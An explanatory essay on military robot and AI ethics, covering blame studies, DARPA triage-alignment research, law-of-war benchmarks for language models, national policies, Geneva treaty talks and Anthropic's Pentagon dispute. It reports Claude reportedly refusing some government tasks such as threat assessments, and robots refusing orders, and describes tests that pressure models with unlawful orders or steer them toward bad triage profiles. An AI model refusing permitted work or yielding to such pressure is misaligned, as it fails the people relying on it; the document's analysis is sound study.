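If the same pattern holds for the robot carrying medicine to twelve patients, people may expect it to drive past the Marine, while forgiving a human medic who stopped for him. But the mine story is an imperfect guide, because the repairman has to kill someone to save the others, whereas the medic only has to choose whom to help. Participants also knew exactly who would die in each case, but a robot on a battlefield road has to work out whether the shape in the ditch is a person.

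Other researchers have found similar results. *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* compared a human with a humanoid robot and an automated system, and participants rated the sacrifice as more permissible than inaction for the two artificial agents. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. Neither repeats the 2015 study exactly, but they make it less likely that its result was a fluke of one story about miners.

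In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021), from the original team, summarise later research in which people said how humans and artificial agents *should* decide. They conclude that people impose the same norms on both, but according to the title of the team's 2015 paper, people apply different ones. The difference in what people expect of humans and machines may therefore depend on the story, and the difference in blame needs separate evidence.

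### Blame for obeying and for refusing

The most relevant evidence comes from *AI in the Sky* (2017), in which Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Scheutz moved the dilemma to a war. In three surveys, participants read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone whose superiors had approved a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The agent either launched the missile or cancelled the strike.

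About 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51 per cent were comfortable making them about the drone. Among those who were comfortable doing so, more than 80 per cent said that the agent should launch, whether it was the human pilot, the AI or the drone. But participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, while their blame for the machines did not clearly differ between the two decisions.

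The researchers think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command. His superiors' approval helps justify launching and makes cancelling look like defiance. People less readily see a machine as part of that chain, so approval excuses it less for launching, and cancelling seems less insubordinate.

This finding is relevant to the commander whose robot refuses to attack a house full of children. Lin and colleagues worried that such refusals would undermine military discipline, but the public may be more forgiving of a robot that refuses than of a soldier who does. However, the agent in the story had approval to strike, and cancelling an approved strike is milder than disobeying an order. The participants also weren't soldiers who depended on that discipline.

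The drone results also leave out the many people who weren't comfortable judging it. Some of them may agree with Lucas that a machine can't be blamed. The others were willing to blame the drone, which could help an officer who wants to avoid responsibility.

Launching could still be wrong, or even unlawful, despite more than 80 per cent support. Proportionality depends on how likely the terrorist attack is and how many people it would kill, and a commander would have to estimate both.

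### People who want no machine to decide

*People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies and concludes that people don't want machines to make such decisions. Participants disliked machines making driving, legal, medical and military decisions, and in two of the studies they disliked it even when the decision turned out well. The perception that machines can neither fully think nor feel helped to explain this aversion.

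Sharkey's remark that a robot "won't really care" seems to express a common intuition. The studies are a reason to expect public resistance to robot medics as well as armed robots, though they can't show whether a machine needs feelings to do what is right. The researchers also tested ways to make machine decisions more acceptable, including limiting the machine to an advisory role. The supply robot that leaves treatment to a medic on the radio comes close to this arrangement.

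These results are compatible with those from the mine, because a person can dislike leaving such decisions to a robot and still expect a robot in that position to save as many people as possible.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has sought medics' judgments instead of the general public's. Its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, covers battlefield triage and similar decisions on which experts disagree. Turek (2024), who managed the programme, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The idea is that a medic will delegate more readily to software that shares her priorities.

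Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how their part of the programme measured these priorities. One of them is "volume of life", the weight a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured soldiers before one who is critically hurt. Someone with a low score may do the opposite, even if fewer people survive. The procedure has four steps:

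1. The medic works through triage scenarios that have no agreed answer, and each of her choices counts as evidence of a high or low score.
2. Researchers turn the scores into a probability distribution, so that the profile shows how much she varies as well as what she usually does.
3. Another team builds software to make choices with a similar distribution.
4. The medic sees the choices of several unnamed decision-makers, and says how far she trusts each one and whether she would delegate to it.

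To compare two profiles, the team uses a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a simple choice between options, it is

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

where $p_i$ is how often the medic chooses option $i$, $q_i$ is how often the software does, and $m_i$ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that a medic puts the larger group first in 80 per cent of cases. Software that does so in 60 per cent of cases has a divergence of about 0.03 from her, and software that does so in 20 per cent has one of about 0.28.

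This kind of comparison can miss disagreements about particular patients. If the medic and the software each put the larger group first in five of ten cases, but never in the same case, their divergence is 0 even though they disagree in all ten. Cohn and colleagues later developed a calibration method that should reduce this problem by comparing each answer with a reference group's answers to the same question.

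Early analysis suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario. That is a lot to ask of a working medic, so the team used fewer and estimated the rest of the curve statistically.

### Aligning the software

The contractor Kitware built some of the programme's decision-makers from large language models. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model rates how strongly each possible choice of patient expresses an attribute, and a simple formula then picks the one whose ratings are closest to the medic's profile.

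For example, a medic might have a score of 0.9 for "merit focus", the tendency to prioritize patients who were not to blame for the situation. If an attacker and his victim are both wounded, and the model rates treating the victim first at 0.8 and treating the attacker first at 0.1, the formula selects the victim because 0.8 is closer to 0.9. An engineer can see both ratings and the medic's score, so this method is easier to check than a model that outputs only a choice of patient. But the language model still produces the ratings, and a wrong rating can lead to a wrong choice.

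*Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which describes Kitware's method, counts an answer as correct if its attribute values are the closest to the target, so the same answer can be correct for one medic and wrong for another. A high score means that the software followed its target, but it does not show whether more soldiers would have lived.

### Would medics delegate to it?

The programme's early results were weak. Cohn and colleagues began with ten participants, some of them laypeople, and found measurable differences in their priorities. They then studied 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics to test whether shared priorities led to trust. The alignment scores did not significantly predict trust for either attribute tested, volume of life or "quality of life" (a preference for patients likely to recover well).

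In the next study, the researchers shortened the scenarios and showed participants a score for how badly each patient was hurt. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. When the team recalculated the results with the calibration method, alignment predicted both outcomes for both attributes. That is encouraging, but would be more convincing if the team had chosen the method before seeing the data.

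In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report stronger results from a larger group. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and give results for 64. When participants had to choose between an AI aligned to a medic's priorities and a baseline AI, they delegated to the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Kitware gives 85 per cent as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60 per cent.

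The 85 per cent comes from a choice between two AIs, so it doesn't measure how often medics would prefer software to a colleague. DARPA's original plan included a human triage professional as a control. Other professionals would see all the decisions without knowing who or what had made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to (DARPA, 2022).

Alignment also explained little of the variation in how much medics trusted different decision-makers. McVay and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 and 0.23 between alignment and trust, which means that alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the differences in the medics' ratings.

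The participants in the studies by Cohn and colleagues didn't know whether they were rating a human or a machine. This isolates the effect of shared priorities well, but a real medic will know when they are dealing with a robot. The studies of people's aversion to machines suggest that this knowledge could matter a good deal, so blinded trials may overstate how much medics would delegate in practice.

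Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the same tools in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Medics completed scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality, and afterwards judged a lead "medic" who did or did not share their priorities. Only later did they learn that this medic was an AI. Dstl's March 2026 account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, describes the trial but gives no results.

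Virtual reality improves on questionnaires because people have to act. McVay and colleagues report that the desk scenarios predicted some of what medics did in a virtual emergency, such as the order in which they treated patients. In work on lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations with an AI-based support tool and monitored what they did. The findings suggest that people may give the tool's data no consideration, contrary to what researchers usually assume. Medics who say they would delegate to a robot may likewise ignore it in an emergency.

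### When the medic's priorities are wrong

Even if the software reproduced a medic's priorities perfectly, it could still break the Geneva rule on medical urgency. If the attacker in the earlier example were a soldier with the more urgent wound, the robot would have to treat him first under the rule. Software aligned to a medic with a high merit focus might treat him last, and the medic would probably trust it more for doing so.

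Another of the programme's attributes, "affiliation focus", measures how far a medic favours members of her own unit. The British trial tested it in cases where the injuries were comparable. When two wounds are equally urgent, a medic has to choose on some other basis, though choosing by nationality would still be unlawful.

A third attribute, "personal safety", measures how much medics protect themselves when they treat patients in danger. A robot that copied a medic's caution would lack the medic's reason for it, since the robot has no life to protect.

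The attribute closest to the Marine's case is "search or stay", the choice between looking for more casualties and treating the patient one already has. Neither the law nor medical training seems to answer this question completely, so it makes sense to ask experienced medics. An army could fix the robot's behaviour where the law is clear and use medics' priorities only for choices like this one.

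Tests of language models have raised the same problem since 2024, when Hu, Ray and colleagues published 62 triage scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. The scenarios cover six attributes, including fairness and moral desert, which the researchers chose partly by interviewing triage experts. A model can be instructed to favour either end of each attribute's scale. *DecisionFlow* (2025), for example, includes prompts for a military triage algorithm with low fairness and others for high risk aversion. Such prompts help test whether a model can follow a profile, but they also show that the method works for bad profiles.

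In a demonstration, *ALIGN* (2025) compares decision-makers on a case in which a thief has the more serious injuries. The baseline model, which has no special alignment, treats him first and gives the severity of his injuries as its reason, as the Geneva rule would require for wounded soldiers. This is the better answer, and an army would make the model worse by aligning it to a medic who thought thieves deserved less care. Scores from 2024 and 2025 models are weak evidence of what current models can do, but aligning a model to such a medic would remain a problem however capable the model became.

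### How hard is a mission, ethically?

DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), concerns weapons. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The programme does not build weapons or design algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said his team didn't know whether it was possible.

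Arkin has taken up the problem with engineers from Lockheed Martin. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a score that keeps law and further ethics separate. A number shows legal compliance, where 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers mean improvements on that minimum. Letters show abilities that go beyond the law:

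- A: the system deliberately reduces civilian harm, accepting some cost to do so.
- B: it avoids attacks that are legal but dishonourable.
- C: it gives some assurance about the justice of the war itself.
- D: it can reason about context to help soldiers with difficult choices.

Arkin's earlier work largely treated obedience to law and orders as enough. Arkin and colleagues now add that a soldier, and hence an autonomous weapon, could act on moral concerns the law doesn't cover. They give the example of child soldiers. It may be legal to shoot them in self-defence, but one should avoid doing so if there is another way.

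The letters are optional, so an army could buy a weapon with none of them, and no letter covers helping the wounded. To produce a score, the team would run many simulated variations of a mission and combine three things: how hard the mission is, what the system's design documents show it can do, and how it behaves in the simulation. The example is again the convoy near the hospital. The paper describes a method but reports no test results.

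*REBAR* (2026), a benchmark with a similar purpose, does report results from a simulated drone. It varied the time of day, rain, fog and altitude to create 215 versions of a mission, at 12 levels of "ethical difficulty". The drone's software recognised objects well and completed its missions at a high rate. But even at low levels of difficulty, it scored poorly on the requirement not to mark targets near civilian bystanders, and *REBAR* concludes that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

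That conclusion is useful because a commander who looked only at completed missions would have thought the software was ready. But "ethical difficulty" is a misleading name for the scale, because rain and fog make it harder to see a civilian without making it harder to know what one owes her. The shelling of the barracks ten minutes before the ceasefire, for example, would be just as hard to judge on a clear day.

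Others want the weapon to work out some of the weights itself. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), an autonomous weapon simulates many versions of a situation, varying the level of protection for its own forces and the proportionality score. It then derives weights for the two and decides whether to fire. Simulations can show how often the two aims conflict, but not how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians. The example also assumes that the weapon can already score both attributes reliably, though doing so is much of what makes proportionality hard to judge.

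In a 2026 survey of tests for machine ethics, Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik found that the field is fragmented and has no agreed standards. Weapons' scores on different tests are therefore hard to compare for now.

### Language models and the law of war

Triage tests usually don't define a correct answer, but targeting tests can use the law of war to mark some answers as wrong. *WARBENCH* (2026) gives language models 136 military scenarios. In some, an attack would make tactical sense but the law restricts it, for instance because the enemy is using human shields or has placed a military target beside a protected building. Other parts of the test degrade the information the model receives or examine whether explicit reasoning improves its decisions.

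This is a better test than asking a model to recite the rule of distinction, because it gives the model an incentive to ignore the rule. But when testing proportionality, testers face the problem Anderson and Waxman described, that only flagrant cases have agreed answers.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that single questions miss risks that build up over time. It therefore puts several language models into a simulated conflict that lasts many turns and measures the legal and moral risk of the targets they choose. For example, a model might refuse to hit a power station on the first day but choose it on the fifth, after losing a battle, and a test that stopped after one answer would record only the refusal.

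Even a long simulation tests only how a model picks from a list of actions described in text, so it can't show whether a robot using that model would recognise the power station through smoke. A model that chooses lawful targets might also still obey an unlawful order. To test this, the simulation has to include an officer who insists on an unlawful strike, perhaps by telling the model that the lawyers have already approved it.

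## What do armed forces, treaty negotiators and AI companies require today?

Armies' own rules, treaties and supply contracts determine what a military robot must do in the field. Most require compliance with the law of war and some human control over attacks. A few go further than the law, and almost none concern helping people.

### National policies

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. Designers must make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who uses one must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules. Senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons, except some defensive and non-lethal types, before development and again before fielding. But the directive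 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't ban weapons that target people.

The requirement of human judgment goes a little further than the law, which regulates attacks without specifying how much of the decision a person must make. However, it sets no standard for good judgment, so an officer who uses her judgment to set a weapon to strike the barracks ten minutes before the ceasefire has met it. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the robot carrying medicine.

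In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, and the directive applies them to weapons. Staff must remain responsible for what the AI does, limit unintended bias, understand how the system works, test it for its defined uses, and be able to switch it off if it malfunctions. These are sensible engineering rules, and the Geneva Conventions contain nothing so specific about software. But a supply robot could satisfy all five without stopping for any casualties, as long as its behavior was predictable and the same towards both sides.

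In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" wording to the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under this wording, a supplier may not forbid a use that the law allows. The department can still set stricter rules for itself, as it does in the 2023 directive.

The British Ministry of Defence asks for more in its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires respect for everyone a military AI system affects, including the people it targets. Project teams should make the effects on people as good as they can and prioritise human life and wellbeing, while taking account of military necessity. The ministry also accepts that using a system may be unethical if it does more harm than good. The policy covers everything from office software to battlefield systems, so it applies to supply robots as well as weapons.

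On a natural reading of the policy, a British supply robot that could save a dying soldier with little disruption to its delivery ought to stop for him, whichever side he fought on. But like the Geneva duty to take "all possible measures", the policy leaves open how long the delivery can wait. In 2024 the ministry added a directive, JSP 936, on how teams should put the principles into practice and manage the risks.

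Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. It treats law as one of five topics, alongside responsibility, governance, trust and traceability. It also suggests that contractors on large programmes write a plan for meeting legal and ethical requirements. This was advice, not official policy, so contractors could ignore it without breaking a rule. Its main attraction is that engineers would consider ethical questions while they could still change the design.

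### The Red Cross position

The ICRC argued in a 2018 report that human control over weapons matters for ethical as well as legal reasons. It held that people should decide whether to use force and bear moral responsibility for that decision, and that leaving it to a machine violates the dignity of the person killed. These reasons concern how the decision to kill is made, so they would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

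A News reported that after the Geneva conference in November 2026, the ICRC again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. The first ban would mostly spell out existing law, since an attacker who can't predict or limit a weapon's effects can't properly apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. The second would change the law, because enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets.

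When the ICRC recommended that second ban in 2021, it cited both ethics and the need to protect civilians and fighters who are *hors de combat*. The need for protection depends partly on how badly machines recognise surrender and wounds, so better recognition would weaken that reason but not the ethical one.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed limiting the autonomous weapons that remained legal to attacks on "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military however they are used, such as tanks. A farmhouse that soldiers have occupied would not qualify. Together, the two rules would stop armies from using autonomous weapons against the terrified conscript or the man Orwell saw holding up his trousers, without requiring a machine to understand why those men should be spared. The soldiers in the barracks would be less safe, because a barracks is arguably military by nature and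 a weapon aimed at the building would kill the people inside.

### How ethics dropped out of the Geneva text

Ethics has become less prominent in the treaty talks. When states renewed the experts' mandate in December 2021, they wanted relevant ethical perspectives to guide the work, according to the United Nations (2022). In their draft of December 2025, the experts still asked for due regard for ethical considerations, but nearly everything else in it was about law.

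In that draft, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States should also be able to deactivate the weapons in time, confine them to a set area, and restrict them to military objects. A weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly without human involvement. The draft repeated the ban on attacking civilians but not the ban on attacking fighters who are *hors de combat*, although that ban would still apply through a general requirement to follow the law of war. It did not address searching for or caring for the wounded.

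The experts finished their final report in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), it dropped the reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to the law of war. It also dropped references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blamed states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes that weakened the text.

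The phrase about ethics was weak to begin with, because a commander could give ethics "due regard" by considering it briefly and then carrying on as planned. But apart from the Martens Clause, whose wording the December draft repeated, the draft contained no other call to consider more than the law. The loss of reliability and traceability may matter more in practice, because testers need to know whether a weapon behaves consistently, and why, before they can tell whether it will meet even the legal requirements.

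The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may also cover more than people expect. At the experts' last session, the chair stated for the record that what matters is a system's capabilities, not the purpose it was designed for, according to a machine-made transcript from the United Nations. An armed ambulance robot that could select and attack targets by itself would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon, even if its makers armed it only to protect patients.

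### Existing law or a new treaty?

A few days later, governments discussed the report at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that they disagreed widely. Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It said that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Arkin makes a similar argument about reducing harm, but he supports a moratorium.

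The American delegate praised the report's passages on human judgment and asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply. Both countries oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in March in an article carried by ThePrint. Before the experts adopted the report, Turkey said that, in its view, the references to control and human judgment created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control over a weapon.

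Austria said different national interpretations could undermine the law, and wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin. South Africa agreed that it was time to negotiate, while Switzerland was open to combining legally binding rules with political commitments. Panama regretted that the report had left out ethical considerations, but most supporters of a treaty argued for clearer law. They therefore disagree with Russia and the United States mainly about whether existing law is specific enough, and only partly about whether law is the right standard.

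Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations by September. Of these, 70 were members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks are held. They made up a majority of its members, but the Convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal.

### The November conference

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. According to Khaama Press, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that Russia also drew out the talks. Ukraine, where both sides in the war rely heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol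 or were willing to accept one.

Julien Thöni, the conference's president, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts have until 2028 to develop it and to recommend whether it should be binding. According to A News, they will address how states apply and implement the law of war for autonomous weapons, "alongside other possible measures".

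This mandate starts from existing law. A state could propose the ICRC's ban on targeting people as one of the other measures, but opponents would probably reply that it goes beyond the law the experts are supposed to apply. That objection would be harder to make against a rule on surrender. An instrument on applying the law could specify how reliably a weapon must recognise someone who is *hors de combat*, which Article 41 of Additional Protocol I leaves open. This would protect some of the people at issue in the moral arguments without asking states to accept a new moral principle.

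Care for the wounded will probably stay outside the talks, because the Convention regulates weapons. States that want a stronger text could turn to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't require consensus. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty from the Assembly might be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the main military powers might stay out.

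### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, went further than the negotiators in its terms for the US military. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, and refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The weapons restriction goes beyond what the law requires, because neither the law of war nor US policy bans such weapons outright.

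Anthropic's stated reason was that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The department answered that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, and that it wanted to be free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose.

A good democratic argument supports the department's position. Voters can replace a government, and courts can try an officer, but neither can do much about a company's usage policy. The argument is weaker where the law is vague or unsettled. The department wrote Directive 3000.09 itself and can rewrite it, so a contract for "any lawful use" leaves it free to relax many of the limits on its conduct. Anthropic's term would have stayed in force until the company agreed to change it.

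After the talks broke down, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Days earlier, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

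The government used two statutes for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the department could choose another supplier, but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had given the company no chance to respond. She also found no evidence for the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software.

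A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that the company may have "noble intentions" but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as reported in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it doing authorised work. They also relied on occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" in the statute too far.

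The California case concerned free speech, fair procedure and the limits of one statute, while the Washington case largely concerned the wording of another. Neither court had to decide whether a language model should be allowed to control a weapon. A victory for Anthropic would protect a supplier that refuses certain terms, but the department could still buy a different model for the same weapon.

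On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, a group of Catholic theologians added a moral argument, telling the court that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

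### Other companies' terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The agreement allows all lawful uses, but the department may not let OpenAI's models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to these rules as they stood at the time, so the department could not loosen the restriction by rewriting its policy later. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause forbids much less than Anthropic's did.

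In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons and committed instead to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new commitment, like OpenAI's contract, relies mainly on standards that governments have already set. A company that relies on these standards avoids claiming moral authority over an army, but it also gives up the chance to object to an attack that is lawful but morally wrong.

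### Limits on use and duties in a machine

Anthropic's contract restriction is stricter than the law, but it limits what a customer may do with a product rather than building a moral duty into a robot. A contract could restrict the use of a truck engine in the same way. The department could comply even if Claude could not recognise a wounded man and contained no information about war.

The company's stated reason for the restriction, that models are unreliable, would no longer hold if tests showed that a model was reliable enough to select targets. Sharkey and others who think that no machine should decide to kill would still object to letting it do so.

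A refusal that engineers train into a model is closer to a built-in duty, because it changes what the machine does, but it may be a very crude one. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary in PJ Media, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Analysts often read violent messages to prevent an attack, so a model that refuses to help them may protect nobody and leave the intended victims in more danger.

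The department was concerned that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The same concern would apply to a robot that refused an order to attack, or abandoned a delivery, because of its own moral reasoning. It applies much less to a robot that stops for casualties under its own army's 15-minute rule.

"Any lawful use" is compatible with such a rule. Stopping to help a casualty is lawful, so the department could require its supply robots to do it and choose a supplier that could meet the requirement. The supplier could build a detector that distinguishes a wounded soldier from a pile of kit, and a medical officer could set the number of minutes.
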